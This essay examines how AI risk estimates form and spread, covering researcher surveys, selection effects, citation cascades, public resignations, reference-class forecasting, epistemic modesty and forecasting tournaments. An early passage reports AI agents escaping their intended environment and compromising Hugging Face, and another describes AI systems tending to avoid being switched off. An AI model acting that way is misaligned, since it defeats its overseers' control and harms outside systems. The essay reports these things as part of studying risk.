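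The expert panel gives better evidence of change because the same people answered twice. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their estimate by a point or less, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The panel has moved towards the safety community's view that AI will matter enormously. These answers don't show whether its view of the danger has changed, because a large impact can also be a good one, and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

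More recent events may have changed minds. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, called for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

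In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That appears close to the safety community's position two years earlier, when about 55% of the published alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. But it doesn't establish a trend, because earlier surveys of AI researchers worded their questions about pace differently. Field offered four answers on when to build AGI, from "never" to "as fast as possible", while the London team asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible. Support for slowing down is also a view about policy, which a researcher could reasonably hold while putting the risk of extinction at 5%, the median in 2016.

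### Selection or better information?

Safety researchers may be more worried than other AI researchers because worried people become safety researchers, or because they have studied the arguments and most of the field hasn't. Their concern adds little to what the field's surveys already show if the first explanation is right, but the field should pay attention to it if the second is.

Selection could easily produce a gap of this size. Between 38% and 51% of the authors surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while about three-quarters of the Summit's respondents gave it 14% or more. Ignoring the differences in wording, a selection ratio of 3 to 5 would turn the first group into the second. Two or three modest filters could produce that ratio if each doubled a worried person's chances of getting through.

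AI researchers are a selected group too. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may bias them towards low estimates of the risk. Someone who believed that AI research might kill everyone would have a reason to leave the field or never enter it, so a survey of AI researchers partly reflects who was comfortable doing the work.

Field argues for better information. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that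 we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. But worry could just as well cause familiarity, since people read about what already concerns them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" statement was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample also included a very small number of safety researchers, who both know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

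Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned 87 respondents to read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one reporting ordinary AI news. The warnings produced no clear change in respondents' views. The sample was small enough that he could have missed a modest effect, and reading a few paragraphs is a poor substitute for years of study. But if researchers were unconvinced simply because they didn't know the arguments, one would expect at least some to change their minds when they first read a good statement of them.

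The Harvard audience's estimates rose by an average of 6 points during the event. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Before the talk, people who knew a great deal about the subject were no more worried than those who knew little. Interest in the topic had brought worried people to the event whether or not they had read the arguments. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried than those who already knew the subject well, which is the reverse of Field's pattern.

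Technical expertise doesn't seem to determine people's forecasts either. In the expert panel's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the roughly 20 expected by chance. The questions were about AI progress and adoption, so the groups might still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

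Some of the disagreement is about the technology itself. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. In Field's survey, safety researchers were also more likely than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI, with average scores of 3.57 and 2.40 out of 5. Someone can follow every step of the argument about instrumental convergence and still think that nobody is close to building a machine it would apply to. The progress of AI since 2024 is more directly relevant to that disagreement than any reading list.

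On this evidence, selection probably accounts for most of the gap, with differing expectations about AGI behind much of it. Better information may also contribute, but the studies that support this explanation can't separate learning from prior interest. A programme that trains new safety researchers could do so fairly easily by asking all applicants for their estimates before choosing among them, and again a year later. If those it accepted were already far more worried than other AI researchers at the start, that would be selection. If their estimates then changed more than those of similar applicants it had turned away, the programme would have changed their minds, but the comparison wouldn't show whether good arguments, and not just new friends, had persuaded them.

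## Citation records and testimony from tight-knit fields

Surveys depend on what researchers are willing to report about themselves, whereas papers and citations record what they did. Three studies of biomedical research have used such records to look for harm from close ties between researchers. These studies can show where a community counted dependent opinions as independent evidence or missed outsiders' ideas, but not whether its members misjudged how many people agreed with them, because none of the studies asked scientists what they thought their colleagues believed.

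### How a weak claim became a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg collected the English-language papers on the claim from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and mapped how they cited one another, which produced a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

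Data supporting the claim came largely from four papers by one laboratory. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the critical papers received about two each. Other researchers mostly left out the critical findings and didn't rebut them.

Papers with no data of their own, such as reviews, then multiplied the apparent support. Some researchers also cited papers that had only suggested the idea as if those papers had shown it to be true. Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths in favour of the claim, where a path is a chain of papers, each citing the next.

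Citation paths multiply quickly, so a huge number of them can lead back to very little evidence. If a field has ten generations of three papers, and each paper cites all three from the generation before, the 30 papers contain only 81 citations, but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths lead from the newest generation to the oldest. If only the oldest papers contain data, every path ends at one of three experiments.

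Greenberg found similar distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, some of which used the claim to justify their funding requests. *Micropublications*, which cites this work, proposes linking each published claim to the data behind it so that readers can check the evidence.

It is less clear that closeness was to blame. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls giving talks for a year or two that cited three twin studies on the genetics of language disorders but omitted a fourth with very different results. The researcher knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with the people who ran it. Findings that contradict a settled view are harder to remember, and even someone working alone can forget them. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* also describes inaccurate and distorted citations as common.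 Greenberg studied a single claim and had no comparison claims from looser communities, so his study shows how dependent support can accumulate but not how much more often this happens in a close field.

### Whether centralised communities replicate less well

A much larger study, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), did make such a comparison. The researchers collected 51,292 claims, published in 3,363 articles, about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes, for instance that a certain chemical makes a certain gene less active. They checked these claims against a separate programme of automated experiments, which had measured the effects of many chemicals on gene activity in cultured cells.

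Claims from a single paper matched the direction of the effect in the new experiments 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims reported by several papers did so 45.5% more often, though the margin of error was wide (22% to 74%).

Danchev and colleagues then looked at the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same people contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, were less likely to replicate than claims from decentralised communities, which had more independent teams and more varied methods. Only about 5% of the published findings on these 2,493 claims opposed them, so a reader who went by agreement alone would have found nearly all of the claims convincing.

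This fits the idea that a second paper by the same people adds less evidence than one by strangers. But strong effects are easier to detect, so they may attract more independent teams and also replicate more often. The method of checking may also favour claims from decentralised communities. A claim that has held up under several methods is more likely to hold up under another, while a claim that is true only in liver tissue may fail in the automated experiments even if nobody made a mistake. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody assigned claims to communities at random.

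### What happens when a star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer to a natural experiment in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose stars survived. The timing of an early death is close to random with respect to what is happening in the field, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the loss.

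After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8% more. Many of them were new to the field. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars held positions of power over journals or grants when they died, so few could have been using that power to keep rivals out. Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers were less likely to enter when the star's collaborators formed a tight network, when the field had settled on a narrow set of ideas, or when the collaborators had influence over publishing and funding. Outsiders may have expected a poor reception and worked on something else.

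If so, a close field can look more united than its potential contributors are, because would-be critics never enter it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that a star's death changes who publishes. Although the deaths were close to random, stars were not randomly assigned to close or loose networks, so close fields may differ from loose ones in other ways. Newcomers may also have been filling the gap left by the star and the collaborators. Highly cited papers can also be wrong, as the beta-amyloid papers show.

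### Private fears in AI

Publication records can't show what people think but never write down. The main source for that is testimony, and AI researchers have given a good deal of it.

One participant in an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers later recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, even though they remembered the survey as anonymous. They were giving 65% to outcomes that they expected many reputable effective altruists to put at 10%, and they worried that this would make them or the community look weird. They answered honestly anyway. But in two conversations with people whom a high figure might have put off, they unintentionally gave lower numbers than usual, which they noticed afterward.

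The median answer to that survey's main question was 10%. If the 65% was an answer to the same question, either the participant really was an outlier and had judged their colleagues correctly, or the colleagues had shaded their answers too.

If people generally soften their public estimates, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than signed ones. The 2021 existential risk survey seemed to fit this pattern, since its results were higher than most of the 15 or so earlier estimates a forum user compared them with. But three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower results than the 2021 one, and noise or differences in wording could explain much of the variation. Social pressure can also raise estimates, depending on who is asking. Respondents who knew that the survey's author considered the risk high may have given higher answers.

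When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he publicly claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. MacInnes quotes him in *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

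Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics regard such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, an explanation that fits Coxon poorly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. However, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Outsiders also can't check what he heard in private conversations.

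Current Anthropic employees soon backed Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes a post by Anna Wang, another employee, who called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

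These replies are good evidence that some well-placed people are afraid, but weaker evidence of how many, because people who agree with a viral post have more reason to reply than people who find it overblown. Coxon's "many" could mean 50 frightened people at a company of 5,000, which is only 1% of the staff. Wang's peers may also be unrepresentative of the industry. Marks's claim about seniority is more specific, and a company could test it by polling its staff. Even if he is right, Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded lab since its founders left OpenAI, so its most senior people may have joined because they were worried.

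The replies also don't show that anyone inside the labs was mistaken about their colleagues' views. If executives tell colleagues about their fears but give journalists a milder version, only the public is misled. Pluralistic ignorance would require employees to hide their fears from one another too.

### One resignation, two kinds of cascade

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but drawn far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Coxon's had 169 million within five days, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people see others voice an opinion and then reveal that they already held it.

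The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how sensitive such cascades can be. To adapt his example, suppose 100 employees all share a worry. The first will speak up regardless, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second employee instead needs to hear from two people, only the first ever speaks, even though all 100 still share the worry. A burst of agreement after one resignation and silence after another therefore doesn't show that opinion changed in between.

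*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg points out that this can make agreement look more widespread than it is. He also thinks public anger about data centres had made the audience receptive, which would help explain the number of views but not why Anthropic's own staff agreed.

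The two explanations differ on whether private opinion changed. In a preference cascade, only public statements would change, so an anonymous poll would give the same result before and after the resignation. In an availability cascade, the poll result would change too. The first explanation seems more likely for senior safety researchers such as Hubinger, whose job is to prevent the outcome they described, though the second may matter more for the wider public.

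People who agreed about the danger also disagreed about what to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay on pacing AI, published the day before, ruled out halting training or technical progress.

### Silence and signed statements

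Worried employees may say nothing because they fear for their jobs or fear looking alarmist, and their silence can badly distort what colleagues hear. Suppose 60 of 100 employees have a serious safety concern and 40 don't. If all 40 unworried employees speak freely but only a quarter of the worried ones do, colleagues hear from 15 worried people and 40 unworried ones. A newcomer who takes this as representative will estimate that 27% are worried, when the true figure is 60%. Coxon's thread probably had the opposite effect for a few days by making it easier for worried people to speak.

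A signed statement can break this kind of silence because nobody has to speak alone. Organisers can collect names privately and publish them together. Employees then know that many colleagues agree, and that those colleagues know it too, which philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate.

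The list has since grown to 1,386 current employees of frontier AI companies. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which makes it hard to argue that senior staff hid all their concerns before Coxon resigned. The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but it doesn't mention extinction. That omission is consistent with Coxon's claim that senior people moderate their language, but any text that has to satisfy more than a thousand people is likely to be moderate.

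Dividing 1,386 by the number of employees gives the share who signed, which may differ from the share who agree. If 10,000 people could have signed, about 14% did, but the others might have disagreed, never seen the statement, disliked its wording or worried about their jobs. If all the signers were sincere, support could be anywhere between 14% and 100%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, since some people may have signed because their chief executive had. The share who signed also depends on which employees are counted. Including the many at Google and Meta who have nothing to do with frontier AI would make it look tiny.

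Signers also don't all believe the same thing. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so someone who wants to slow down immediately can sign the statement alongside someone who hopes never to use the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

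The list also cannot show how far the agreement had been hidden. To measure that, the organisers would have needed to ask employees beforehand how many of their colleagues would sign. If the typical guess had been 200, the final count would be strong evidence that employees had underestimated how many colleagues agreed, but if it had been 1,400, the public would have learned from the statement something that employees already knew.

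## Outside-view checks and how forecasts turned out

A community can know exactly what its members think and still be wrong about the world. One safeguard is to take an outside view, which can mean either looking up how similar cases turned out or asking people outside the community what they think.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) explains the check, comparing a forecast with similar cases, through a story from Kahneman's career. He was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the project would take, and all the answers fell between 18 and 30 months. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team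 was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

The team members were right that their colleagues agreed with them, so an anonymous poll would only have confirmed their shared error. The correction came from the team's own expert, who already knew the relevant record when he wrote down his optimistic estimate but hadn't thought to use it.

Lovallo and Kahneman later set out a procedure, now known as reference class forecasting:

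1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including the failures.
3. Guess where the present case falls within that range.
4. Estimate how well such guesses have predicted results before, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
5. Move the guess towards the class average. The lower the correlation, the further it should move.

Suppose the curricula that teams finished took 8.5 years on average, and Kahneman's team expected to match the fastest, at 7 years. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (7 − 8.5) = 8.2 years. That forecast assumes the team finishes, and there is a 40% chance it never will.

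Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) treats reference classes and other people's disagreement as parts of one practice. A reader objected in the comments that people can reason from a reference class without deferring to anyone. A person's independent impression can therefore include the record of similar cases, as long as they looked at that record themselves.

### Which cases count as similar

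Reference classes work best when the cases are very similar. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) asked some people to plan their Christmas shopping in detail, and those people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others were asked only for a date, and on average they expected to finish four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before, so the date they finished the previous year would probably have predicted this better than a detailed plan.

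Choosing a reference class is much harder for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. One defensible choice is major new technologies. If people have invented 100 of them and none has wiped out humanity, Laplace's formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%. Another is encounters with a more capable kind of mind. At least four other human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, and all of them died out. With four cases, the same formula gives (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%.

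Both reference classes have flaws. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the perfect safety record was guaranteed. Four species are a tiny sample, and researchers still disagree about why they disappeared. But rejecting a class for these reasons requires reasoning about causes, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls the resulting stand-off, in which each side insists on its own class, "reference class tennis". He accepts the outside view for things like Christmas shopping, but thinks that in new situations people have to build a model of how things work and test it. A reviewer of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) agrees that people misuse the outside view to dismiss theory, but thinks he goes "a bit overboard" in attacking it. Yudkowsky seems to be right about extinction, at least, because the historical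 record barely narrows the answer if two reasonable classes give 1% and 83%.

### The dispute over epistemic modesty

If the record can't settle a question, a community might defer to other people. Lewis defends a strong form of this, which he calls epistemic modesty. He thinks a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally good judge, and much less than an expert's.

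Lewis's argument starts with two equally reliable people, Adam and Beatrice. After telling each other everything they noticed about a tree, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows only their estimates and that they are equally reliable should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, because being Adam is no evidence that he is right. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because of the shape of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% already took them into account.

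Yudkowsky accepts something like this for people he has found to be his equals. His colleague Anna Salamon once heard his reasons for writing a teaching script and still advised him to improvise a class and see what happened. He spent about two months writing the script anyway, and it failed. He concluded that she was as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to disagree with her.

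Yudkowsky objects to assuming that people are generally equally reliable. He thinks people should use everything they know about their own reliability, including any training in avoiding particular errors. The usual reply is that a crackpot would say the same. He answers that dreamers often believe they are awake, yet someone who is awake needn't assign a one-in-three chance to being asleep. Lewis would ask the confident amateur, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have ideological biases isn't enough, because amateurs have them too and know less economics.

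The two also disagree about how far to trust experts. Yudkowsky argues that bad incentives can make whole institutions predictably wrong, and gives the Bank of Japan's monetary policy as an example. Lewis replies that even badly motivated experts' conclusions usually depend partly on what is true. A drug company wants favourable trial results whether or not its drug works, but those results are easier to get if the drug works.

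Even if experts are sometimes wrong, an outsider benefits only if they can tell when. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns sloppy reasoners that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Lewis thought in 2017 that the rationalist community, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, had one big success, on AI, and little else. A commenter thought its record was very strong. Their disagreement was factual, but neither had a systematic list of cases.

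Modesty also requires a consensus to defer to. Yudkowsky asks why modest people don't believe in God when most of humanity does. Lewis puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He discounts most believers because they did not form their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. These are the right kinds of correction, but he admits that making them starts to look like the inside-view reasoning that modesty was meant to replace.

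On AI risk, a modest person would first have to decide whether the experts are AI researchers, safety researchers or professional forecasters. Where experts disagree, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. So a modest safety researcher wouldn't have to replace her 25% with the typical AI researcher's 5%, but she wouldn't be sure of either figure.

Widespread deference also has drawbacks. Suppose Beatrice adopts 60% and a third person, Charlie, asks what she thinks. If his own impression is 40%, he should average Adam's 80%, Beatrice's original 40% and his own 40% to get 53%. If he uses Beatrice's revised figure instead, he gets 60%, because he counts Adam's opinion twice. Another commenter simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person mixed their own observation with the average so far. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true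 weight, even though a good deal of deference made individual guesses more accurate. Lewis also recommends sharing independent impressions as the remedy. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust makes a narrower case for modesty, that it is permissible where people with limited abilities work together, as on a jury.

### Pooling two groups' estimates

Suppose a modest person wants to combine an estimate of 25% from safety researchers with one of 5% from AI researchers, and that both groups answered exactly the same question. A common method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. The odds are 1 to 3 and 1 to 19, so the pooled odds are

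√(1/3 × 1/19) = 1/7.55,

or a probability of about 12%. A plain average of the percentages would give 15%.

The answer depends heavily on the weights.

| Weight on the 25% group | Weight on the 5% group | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 25% | 75% | 8% |
| 2% | 98% | 5% |

The last row gives every person the same weight, assuming 59 people gave the higher estimate and 2,778 the lower one, as in the Summit and AI Impacts surveys. That would be right only if everyone's errors were independent. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, the 59 people count as 3.2 independent opinions and the 2,778 as 3.3, so the two groups should get about equal weight.

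Averaging also assumes that the groups are judging much the same evidence. If safety researchers know everything that other AI researchers know, plus some further arguments, and are equally good at weighing evidence, the best estimate is theirs, 25%. If the further arguments are worthless, the best estimate is the other researchers' 5%.

If the two groups instead have entirely separate evidence, averaging can give an answer that is far too low or too high. If everyone had started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the safety researchers' evidence must have multiplied the odds by 33 and the AI researchers' evidence by 5.2 to produce their estimates. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 172, which gives 63%, far above either group's estimate. If everyone had started at 50%, both groups' evidence would have lowered the odds, and the combined estimate would be 1.7%. Anyone who pools the two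 figures needs other information to decide what the groups share.

### A tournament that changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and outsiders together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

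In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters were closer to being outsiders, since 9% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts.

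Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. Some participants have offered more ordinary explanations, such as that teammates were mostly anonymous and their notes often hasty. One recalled that replies usually took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Better conversations might have changed more minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller format that the institute later tried with 22 people.

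Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. One possible explanation is that they projected their own views onto others.

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This pattern could arise even if sceptics had no better judgment than anyone else. If all participants assumed that the others agreed with them, those with estimates near the middle of the group would predict the others' forecasts much better than those with estimates far above it, no matter who was right about extinction.

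### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
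| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. It is therefore fairer to compare the groups' average probabilities, which favour the experts by a factor of 2.5, than to multiply the four probabilities together, which makes the experts' forecasts look 65 times better.

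The experts did not have this advantage outside AI. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. They may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in every technology. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

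Two mechanical rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical individual. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation but was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The questions suited such rules, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, a community that wants an outside check on a near-term forecast should probably start by extending the trend, which takes much less effort than collecting forecasts from 169 people.

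Pooling works better when the pool leaves out poor forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Organisers can choose the best forecasters this way only when they have results to judge them by.

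Newer results on AI are consistent with the tournament's. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored about 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

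Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He explains that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue or fade, so he often guessed halfway between. This was a reference class problem, and his halfway guesses were too slow because the faster trend held.

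The timing of Todd's exercise also favours his conclusion, because a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low by July but can't be proved too high until December. Todd mentions that one of his own forecasts, a revenue figure of $225 billion, might still prove too optimistic. But the timing can't explain misses as large as the ones in mathematics. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything, since most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

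Forecasts by people with views typical of the AI safety community have also been compared with results. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research, too high on one coding test, and too low on cybersecurity. They expected the revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

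They also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the true share was roughly 0.6%. Worried people might well expect others to become worried too, which could explain the error, but many respondents may just have picked a small round number. On AI capabilities, though, their record suggests the community had little reason to defer to outsiders who expected slower progress.

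### From benchmarks to extinction

A good record of forecasting AI progress only partly supports a forecast of catastrophe, because people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of AI extinction risk when told to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their original estimate of 0.38% gives about 1.5%, half the experts' estimate. Their misses on benchmarks are a good reason for them to raise their estimates, but their answers under that assumption suggest that much of the disagreement could remain.

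The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. This was a weak test because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and someone good at forecasting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into AI.

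Waiting for more results will help to judge forecasts about AGI, but hardly at all those about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03 (99.62/97). If it doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts in this area, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the final outcome are hard to find.

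Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the format mattered less for the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already considered the subject. But a commenter pointed out that even a much weaker effect could greatly change the participants' estimates.

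Communities can now also ask AI systems for an outside opinion. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds. AI forecasters would have the same trouble with extinction as human forecasters, since nobody can train or score them on it. They have also learned from much of the same writing as the people consulting them, so their agreement with the AI safety community would be weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had never read its essays.

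## Adversarial collaboration between opposed researchers

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, agree in advance on what the results would mean, and publish it jointly. Each believes the position they are arguing for, unlike a colleague assigned to play the critic. Researchers can defer to their opponents' estimates without knowing the reasons for them, and collaborating is a way to learn those reasons.

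Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, set out a protocol that Kahneman had originally drafted. Later projects also ask each side to show that it can describe the other's view fairly. With that addition, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Each side states the other's view, and both agree on a description of what they disagree about.
2. They appoint a trusted colleague as arbiter, who settles disputes and controls the data.
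3. They design a study together. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more after seeing the results.
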